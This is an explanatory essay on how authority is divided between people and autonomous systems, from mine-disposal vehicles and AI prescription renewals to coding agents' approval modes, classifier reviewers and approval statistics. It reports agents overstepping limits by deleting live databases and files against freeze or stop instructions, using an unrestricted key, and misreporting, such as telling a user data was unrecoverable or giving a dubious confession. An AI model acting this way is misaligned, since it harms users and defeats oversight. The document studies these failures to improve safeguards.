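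Testing the parts separately can support a claim of a lower error rate than trials of the whole system could. If the vehicle misidentifies one object in 1,000, a separate sensor misses one diver in 1,000, and the errors are independent, both should occur together about once in a million cases. Testing each part takes thousands of trials instead of millions. But murky water could easily cause both errors, in which case they would not be independent and the calculation would not hold.

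Fisher and colleagues found that existing standards barely addressed autonomy or uncertainty. The car industry has since filled part of the gap. Salako and Muhammad list ISO 21448, which covers dangers that arise when no component has failed, ISO/PAS 8800 for AI components, and UL 4600, which covers how to scrutinise the evidence for a safety claim. A navy could borrow from these standards, but they weren't written for mine disposal. Standards for the layer of principles are further behind. In 2024, Leahy and colleagues, who included Fisher, were still calling for standards on ethical, legal and social expectations.

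The safety case also has to stay up to date. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) recommends safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show whether the safety case's claims still hold. If the safety case assumes weak currents, for example, the vehicle should record the currents it encounters.

### Handing over one step in stages

A navy can transfer authority for a single subtask gradually. The table shows one way to do this for firing the charge.

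| Stage | Evidence needed to enter it | What should reverse the move |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The machine recommends; the officer fires | Basic tests of the software | The recommendations mislead officers |
| 2. The machine fires after approval | The approval check and interlock work, including when engineers try to defeat them | Any detonation without a valid approval |
| 3. The machine fires unless the officer vetoes it | The machine alone does about as well as the machine with its officer; vetoes arrive in time | A wrong detonation, an unreliable link or a change of software or seabed |
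| 4. The machine fires and reports | A long record at stage 3, with independent checks of what it destroyed | Any of the above, or missing reports |

The navy needs its statistical evidence before stage 3, because from then on the machine acts unless the officer vetoes the step. The navy shouldn't treat the lack of a veto as evidence that the machine was right, since the officer may not have looked. An independent team should examine a random sample of objects before the vehicle destroys them.

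Returning a step to human authorisation should be easier than giving it to the machine. The navy should set the triggers for returning it in advance, because a commander with a convoy waiting will be tempted to explain a failure away. It also has to keep its officers in practice, or it will have nobody competent to take the decision back.

Utah is trying a staged transfer with repeat prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce describes the terms for the company Legion, whose AI renews some psychiatric medicines. Doctors review the first 250 requests before they reach the pharmacy, and the required rate of agreement with the AI is above 98%. They review the next 1,000 after they reach the pharmacy, with a threshold above 99%, before the programme moves to monthly random samples. A case goes straight to a human if there are signs of suicidal thoughts, mania or pregnancy, or if the patient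 asks.

These thresholds are clear, but meeting them is weak statistical evidence. Four disagreements in 250 would pass, although the true disagreement rate could still be about 3.6%. The AI and the doctor may also agree and both be wrong, because neither has some important fact about the patient.

An earlier Utah programme, run by Doctronic, was still in its first phase after seven months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company's doctors agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended. The figure rises to 97% if a renewal counts as agreed when either the first doctor or a second one agrees. Whoever sets an agreement threshold therefore has to specify how to count disagreements.

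Reversal can also be partial. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that several medicines, including one for irregular heartbeats, had come off Doctronic's list after safety concerns. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lets the state end the whole arrangement at any time and for any reason.

### Steps that may never qualify

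Spayne, Lacey and colleagues, in *Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?*, expect that some autonomous systems will never earn certification. Spayne is a Royal Navy weapon engineer who specialises in mine disposal. The researchers argue that nobody can fully assure a system whose response to a new situation is unpredictable, and that trying often costs more than employing a person. They would first ask whether the job needs autonomy. If it does, the system would receive interim accreditation, then full accreditation after extensive safe use, and the navy could withdraw either at any time. These are preliminary conclusions from doctoral research, based on a literature review and 20 interviews. No test result would satisfy people who think that certain decisions belong to humans however accurate the machine is.

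Others argue that waiting for better evidence also leads to deaths. Dstl warns against using systems too late as well as too soon. Matt Pavelle, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that failure to take medication causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and attributed about 30% of the problem to difficulty in getting prescriptions. His company sells faster renewals, so he has a commercial interest in this argument. Faster renewals also wouldn't help patients who can't afford the medicine, which is one of the difficulties he cites.

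In mine clearance, whether the vehicle should detonate mines without approval depends on who is in danger during the delay. Suppose that officers' approval prevents 16 wrong detonations, each with a 1% chance of killing one person. That saves 0.16 lives on average. But suppose approval also adds five days to the work, each with a 0.5% chance that a ship hits a mine and ten people die. The delay then causes 0.25 deaths on average, so letting the vehicle fire alone would be safer. If the ships can wait outside the channel, the delay costs money but doesn't endanger them, and officers should keep approving detonations. The navy should also check whether putting more officers on watch could shorten the delay.

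## How is authority divided when the system is a software agent?

AI agents need a division of authority just as a mine-hunting vehicle does, but it is harder to set one in advance.

A mine-hunting mission has roughly the same steps every time, so a designer can give each one a level of authority before the vehicle leaves. But software agents create, change, reorder and hand out tasks while they run, whereas older automation followed a workflow that people had designed (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, 2026). A company can't assign authority to a subtask that doesn't exist yet, so it has to attach authority to what an action does, much as Miller's default for weapons covers any task that releases a weapon, wherever that task sits in the tree.

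The agent's possible actions are also open-ended. A disposal vehicle has one or two ways to set off a mine, but an agent that can run commands on a computer can destroy a record by deleting it, overwriting it, running a program it has written, or changing a setting so that the record expires overnight.

A critical step may also look like any other command. In SQL, the usual language for databases, a SELECT command lists the records that match a condition, while a DELETE command with the same condition destroys them. Sometimes even the wording is identical, as with a command that sends code to a shared store, which is routine if the store is private but leaks the code if it is public.

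One advantage of software is that a company can often test a deletion on a copy of its database, whereas a navy can't rehearse an explosion on a copy of the seabed. The company can often also delay the real deletion for a month.

### Clearing out old customer accounts

Suppose an online shop with 200,000 customer accounts asks an agent to remove the ones that nobody has used for three years. The table gives each step one of Miller's levels of authority. (The shop and its numbers are invented.)

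| Step | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Settle what "unused" means | Recommend | Only the shop knows whether a subscriber who pays but never logs in counts as a user |
| Query the database | Full | The query changes nothing, and the agent can repeat a bad one in seconds |
| Take out accounts with unpaid bills, complaints or legal disputes | Inform | The manager needs to see what the agent left out, and why |
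| Back up the accounts and test the backup | Inform | This adds a copy and removes nothing |
| Email the customers a warning | Approval | Nobody can recall thousands of emails |
| Deactivate the accounts for 30 days | Override | The manager can reactivate them, and complaints will reveal mistakes |
| Delete the accounts permanently | Approval | Nobody can restore them once the backup has expired |
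| Compare what has gone with the approved list | Inform | The manager needs to know about any difference |

The first step is the most likely to cause a bad deletion, although it touches no data. Suppose the agent decides by itself that "unused" means "no login", and the query returns 12,400 accounts, of which 310 belong to paying subscribers. A manager who checks 50 accounts at random has a 28% chance of seeing none of the 310. It would be better to have the agent count the accounts on the list that made a payment in the last year. That count should be zero, so the manager would notice 310 immediately.

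Approval for the deletion should cover a fixed list of accounts, not a condition such as "all unused accounts", because the condition may match different accounts by the time the agent acts. A customer may also log in between the approval and the deletion, so the software should delete only accounts that are on the approved list and still qualify. The request also has to state what else will be deleted, because in many databases deleting a customer automatically deletes the linked records, which might include invoices the shop must keep for the tax office.

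Some of these levels depend on the business. A sock shop can apologise if it deactivates an account by mistake, but the same mistake at a pharmacy might leave someone without medicine, so the pharmacy should require approval for deactivation as well. If the shop requires approval only for "deletion", the agent could shorten the period for which the database keeps inactive accounts, and the records would be deleted without approval. The rule should cover any permanent loss of customer records, however the agent causes it.

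### How current products decide when to ask

Products for programmers have the most developed rules, because programmers were the first to use agents heavily. These products combine fixed lists of actions, user-written rules, and automatic risk assessments.

Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, uses all three. In its late-November 2026 documentation, Anthropic gives the order in which the product checks an action, with some exceptions at each stage:

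1. If the action matches one of the user's rules, the rule settles whether the product allows it, refuses it or asks.
2. Reading, and editing files in the project's own folder, go ahead without a question.
3. Almost everything else goes to a classifier, a second language model that judges whether the action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives a reason and can look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the product goes back to asking the user.

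By default, the classifier blocks mass deletions in cloud storage, changes to live systems, and the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session began. The user can lift many of these blocks in conversation by naming both the action and what makes it dangerous. For example, a "force push" overwrites the shared history of a project's code. Telling the agent "you can force-push" is not enough, because the user must also name the branch. An officer's approval of a detonation needs similar details. The user's permission covers one action unless the user grants it as a standing permission.

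This "auto mode" became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans in August 2026, and by late November it was the default for interactive sessions on every plan. When a program starts Claude Code and no person is there to answer, the agent instead begins in manual mode, and Claude Code blocks any action that would need approval.

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two layers of control in the company's programming agent, Codex. A sandbox, enforced by the computer's operating system, limits which files the agent can change and whether it can reach the internet. An approval policy determines when the agent must stop and ask, typically when it needs to go outside the sandbox. The user can answer these requests or send them to a reviewing agent. OpenAI's *权限* ("Permissions"), a Chinese edition of the documentation from September 2026, recommends that users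 start by approving requests themselves for most tasks. Users must switch on automatic review in the settings, and changing the reviewer doesn't enlarge the sandbox.

Other agents offer similar choices. Anthropic lets users of its browser agent approve each action themselves, let software approve actions, or skip approvals. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can manage a person's email, has a mode that runs actions on an approved list, sends the rest to an automatic reviewer, and asks a person when the reviewer can't safely approve an action.

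Each method leaves a gap:

| Method | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | Reading a file never needs approval | An action that the designers didn't foresee |
| User's rule | Never run a certain delete command | The same deletion in different words |
| Boundary | Ask before leaving the project folder | Damage inside the folder |
| Label on a tool | Always ask before using a tool marked "destructive" | A tool whose maker didn't mark it |
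| Automatic judgement | A second model assesses the action | An action that it wrongly thinks the user authorised |

In automatic review, one program approves another's request. Anthropic and OpenAI both use separate models for the two roles. OpenAI's *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) says that an agent built to finish the user's task is under pressure to treat approval as one more obstacle. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the reviewing classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's commentary, so the agent can't persuade it to approve a command.

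However, separate models aren't necessarily independent. In *Agentic Artifact Creation*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 259 works on agents that build things such as software and posters. They warn that a model used as a judge may add little evidence if it shares the blind spots of the model it judges. Claude Code's classifier is itself a Claude model by default.

### How often people say yes

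Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its requests for permission, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because most of the requests are probably harmless and "yes" is then the right answer. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment. It hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study, and partway through each session replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. (Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it.)

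The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%), while the classifier stopped 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, which fits the earlier evidence on complacency.

The testers stopped only six commands that the classifier allowed. Requiring approval from both would therefore have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone.

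The testers were working on someone else's code in an artificial environment, so they had less reason to be careful than people whose own files are at risk. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because people get more use out of an agent that doesn't keep stopping. Its evidence from real sessions supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

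The classifier does worse on the agent's real mistakes. Anthropic collected 52 cases in which Claude Code had tried to do more than its user wanted, and the classifier let 17% of them through. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly judged that the user had consented to it. For example, one user had said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed change to the code), and the classifier treated this as permission for a force push. Anthropic considers the classifier a big improvement on having no checks, but arguably worse than carefully reviewing every action, and still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

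Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, but only 3% of its individual requests. Many of the plan rejections probably concern taste or method rather than danger, so the two figures don't measure the same thing. Still, a person can have an opinion about a plan, whereas the fortieth command of the afternoon may mean little to them. The shop's manager would do better to spend ten minutes reviewing the definition of "unused" and the final list than to approve every query.

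#### How practice changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervised Claude Code before auto mode became the default. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among those with around 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.)

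Anthropic interprets the change as people moving from approving each action to watching and stepping in, or from being in the loop to being on it. Part of the change could occur even if people paid no more attention than before. Someone who approves every action can refuse a bad one and has little need to interrupt, so interruptions would rise when approvals stop. The people who reach 750 sessions are also those who liked the agent enough to keep using it.

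The study also covered nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. About 73% appeared to have a person in the loop in some way, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. A Claude model made these classifications without information about what happened outside the agent.

If roughly 0.8% of actions are irreversible, requiring human approval only for those would produce about 80 requests per 10,000 actions. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustration from OpenAI's own use of Codex, in which 720 of 10,000 actions needed to leave the sandbox. Under manual approval, each of these would have interrupted the user. An automatic reviewer instead approved 713 and refused seven. After four of the refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user, so there were three interruptions instead of 720. However,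 in tests with invented cases of an agent doing more than it should, the reviewer refused only about 90%, and Trębacz and colleagues state that it does not guarantee security.

### Roles, delegation and checkpoints

Several proposals try to describe the division of authority more generally. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the role that is left for the user:

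| User's role | What the user does | Where it fits in the shop's task |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Directs the work and calls on the agent for help | A manager writes the query and the agent corrects it |
| Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the agent | They divide the checks between them |
| Consultant | Gives preferences or expertise when the agent asks | The agent asks what "unused" means |
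| Approver | Decides on risky steps or ones where the agent is stuck | The manager approves the final list |
| Observer | Watches, and can stop the agent | The agent runs the query |

Naming the person's job has an advantage over Sheridan's ten levels because it prompts a company to check whether anyone is doing that job. But the right-hand column uses all five roles for one task, so a single level for the whole agent would hide how authority differs between subtasks, just as it would for a mine-hunting vehicle.

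Trumpler and colleagues object that such levels are coarse and depend on the judgement of whoever assigns them. They proposed a continuous score for each task and tested it in a simulation of companies that pass orders for beer along a supply chain. The agents' autonomy had only a weak relationship with costs. Companies near the start of the chain did better with more autonomous agents, while those closer to the customer did worse. The simulation is weak evidence about real businesses, but it gives a reason not to assume that a higher score is better.

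Agents increasingly hand work to other agents, which creates a problem that the vehicle's officer doesn't have. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, Google DeepMind, 2026) treats delegation as a transfer of authority and responsibility as well as work. It proposes that an agent should hand over a task only if someone can check the result, and should divide the task further if nobody can. An agent that passes on part of its job should also pass on only the permissions that part needs. In the shop, a helper that counts unpaid bills would get permission to read the bills and nothing else. The paper proposes this design but doesn't test it.

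Claude Code shows why the second rule is useful. A helper agent receives its instructions from the main agent in the place where a user's instructions would normally appear, so every task looks to the helper as if a person had authorised it. Anthropic therefore has the classifier check each task when the main agent delegates it, while the classifier can still tell whether the user asked for it.

Singapore's government published a Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit in advance what an agent can access, keep named people accountable, and require a person's approval at set checkpoints, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions. It also advises them to check that human oversight continues to work. Unlike the EU's AI Act, the framework is voluntary, and each organisation must decide which of its agents' actions count as high-stakes.

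#### More choices than yes and no

An agent that reaches the limit of its authority can do more than request approval. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, a report from researchers who study groups of interacting agents, list acting, asking, waiting, interrupting, refusing and transferring control. The agent should consider how long an answer may take and whether some actions are already under way. The report recommends reviving the older work on adjustable autonomy, including the planned sequences that replaced the fixed time limit in Electric Elves. For instance, if the shop's manager is on holiday, the agent can deactivate the accounts, postpone the deletion and ask again in a week.

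Agents could use their own confidence to choose between these options, and for some questions they should. For example, an agent that isn't sure which table holds the login dates should ask. But neither confidence nor ability can substitute for authority, and Trumpler and colleagues also separate what an agent is permitted to decide from how independently it acts. An agent might correctly be 99.9% sure that an account has been idle for three years, but the shop's lawyers may have told everyone to keep that customer's records for a court case. Being more certain about the login dates wouldn't help. Mirsky and colleagues likewise hold that an agent that gains autonomy must still respect the limits its user has chosen. They add that expressing confidence is a separate skill from telling one's right judgements from one's wrong ones.

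### When an instruction to ask did not hold

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building software with an agent from Replit. He had declared a freeze on changes, and SFist (2025) reports that his instructions included "always show all proposed changes before implementing". The agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Fortune (2025) reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. Lemkin restored the data, although the agent had told him he couldn't.

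Replit responded mostly by changing what the agent could access. It began automatically separating development databases from live ones, "to prevent this categorically", as Masad put it in a post that Tom's Hardware quoted. It also improved the system for restoring data and started work on a mode in which the agent can only plan.

Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, described a similar failure in February 2026. She had asked OpenClaw to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, and had told it "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was too big for the model's working memory, so the software replaced the earlier conversation with a shorter version, a process called compaction. In Yue's account, which Willison (2026) reproduces, compaction removed the instruction to wait, and the agent began deleting emails.

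Her veto failed as well. Her screenshot shows three messages in three minutes telling the agent to stop, while it carried on issuing commands. She had to run to her computer, and Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she ended the deletion by shutting down the processes there. Her messages reached the conversation, so the communication link was working. But a stop order sent as a message depends on the model to act on it, so an emergency stop has to be a control that works whatever the model does.

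Both accounts come from the people affected, with screenshots, and in Lemkin's case the company confirmed the main facts. The agents' own explanations are much weaker evidence. Replit's agent wrote that it had "panicked". SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports that Yue's agent, when asked about her instruction, replied that it remembered the instruction and had violated it. That reply is hard to reconcile with the explanation that compaction had removed the instruction. A language model can produce a plausible confession without any record of why it acted, so an investigator should rely on the logs.

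Later cases involved limits other than an instruction to ask for approval. In April 2026, a programming agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* gives the founder's account, in which the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment and used a digital key with unrestricted powers. The same command destroyed the backups stored with the database, and the deletion took nine seconds, too little time for anyone to veto it. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, puts the outage at 30 hours.

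In September 2026, Claude Code reportedly deleted about 48,000 project files in 103 seconds after a developer had told it to change only a test copy. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* treats the deletion as an allegation. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, attributes it to a Windows feature that redirects one folder to another, so the agent may have been trying to follow the instruction. Cross also describes a law professor who lost a year of lecture notes in November when he asked Claude to renumber some pages. He recovered them because Dropbox had kept older versions where the agent couldn't reach them.

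Such stories don't show how common the problem is, since people rarely report the times an agent waits as told. SmarterArticles describes an October 2026 study by researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon in which agents exceeded the authority their users had given them in 19.2% of several thousand test runs. The rate in everyday use could be quite different, because it depends on what people ask agents to do.

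An instruction in a conversation is text that a model has to retain, interpret and apply to the right object, and the incidents include failures of at least two of these. Anthropic acknowledges the first problem in its documentation. The classifier treats "don't push" as a reason to block, but it rereads the conversation each time, so compaction can remove the limit, and users who want a hard guarantee should write a rule instead. Rules can fail too. The shop could put its requirement in any of four places:

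| Where the requirement is | For the permanent deletion | How it can still fail |
|---|---|---|
| In the conversation | "Don't delete anything until I approve the list" | The agent loses or misreads the instruction |
| In the product's rules | The product refuses the database's delete command | The agent runs a program that deletes the accounts another way |
| In the agent's credentials | The agent's login can read accounts but not delete them | The agent finds a more powerful login, as at PocketOS |
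| In a separate system | A deletion service accepts only a list that the manager has signed | The manager signs the wrong list |

The last two take more work to set up and also block the agent when it is right, but the shop doesn't need them for every step. It can let the agent query and check freely with a read-only login, and build the separate service for the emails and the permanent deletion. Someone at the shop still has to make sure that no unrestricted key is in a file where the agent can find it, and that the agent's login can't reach the backups.
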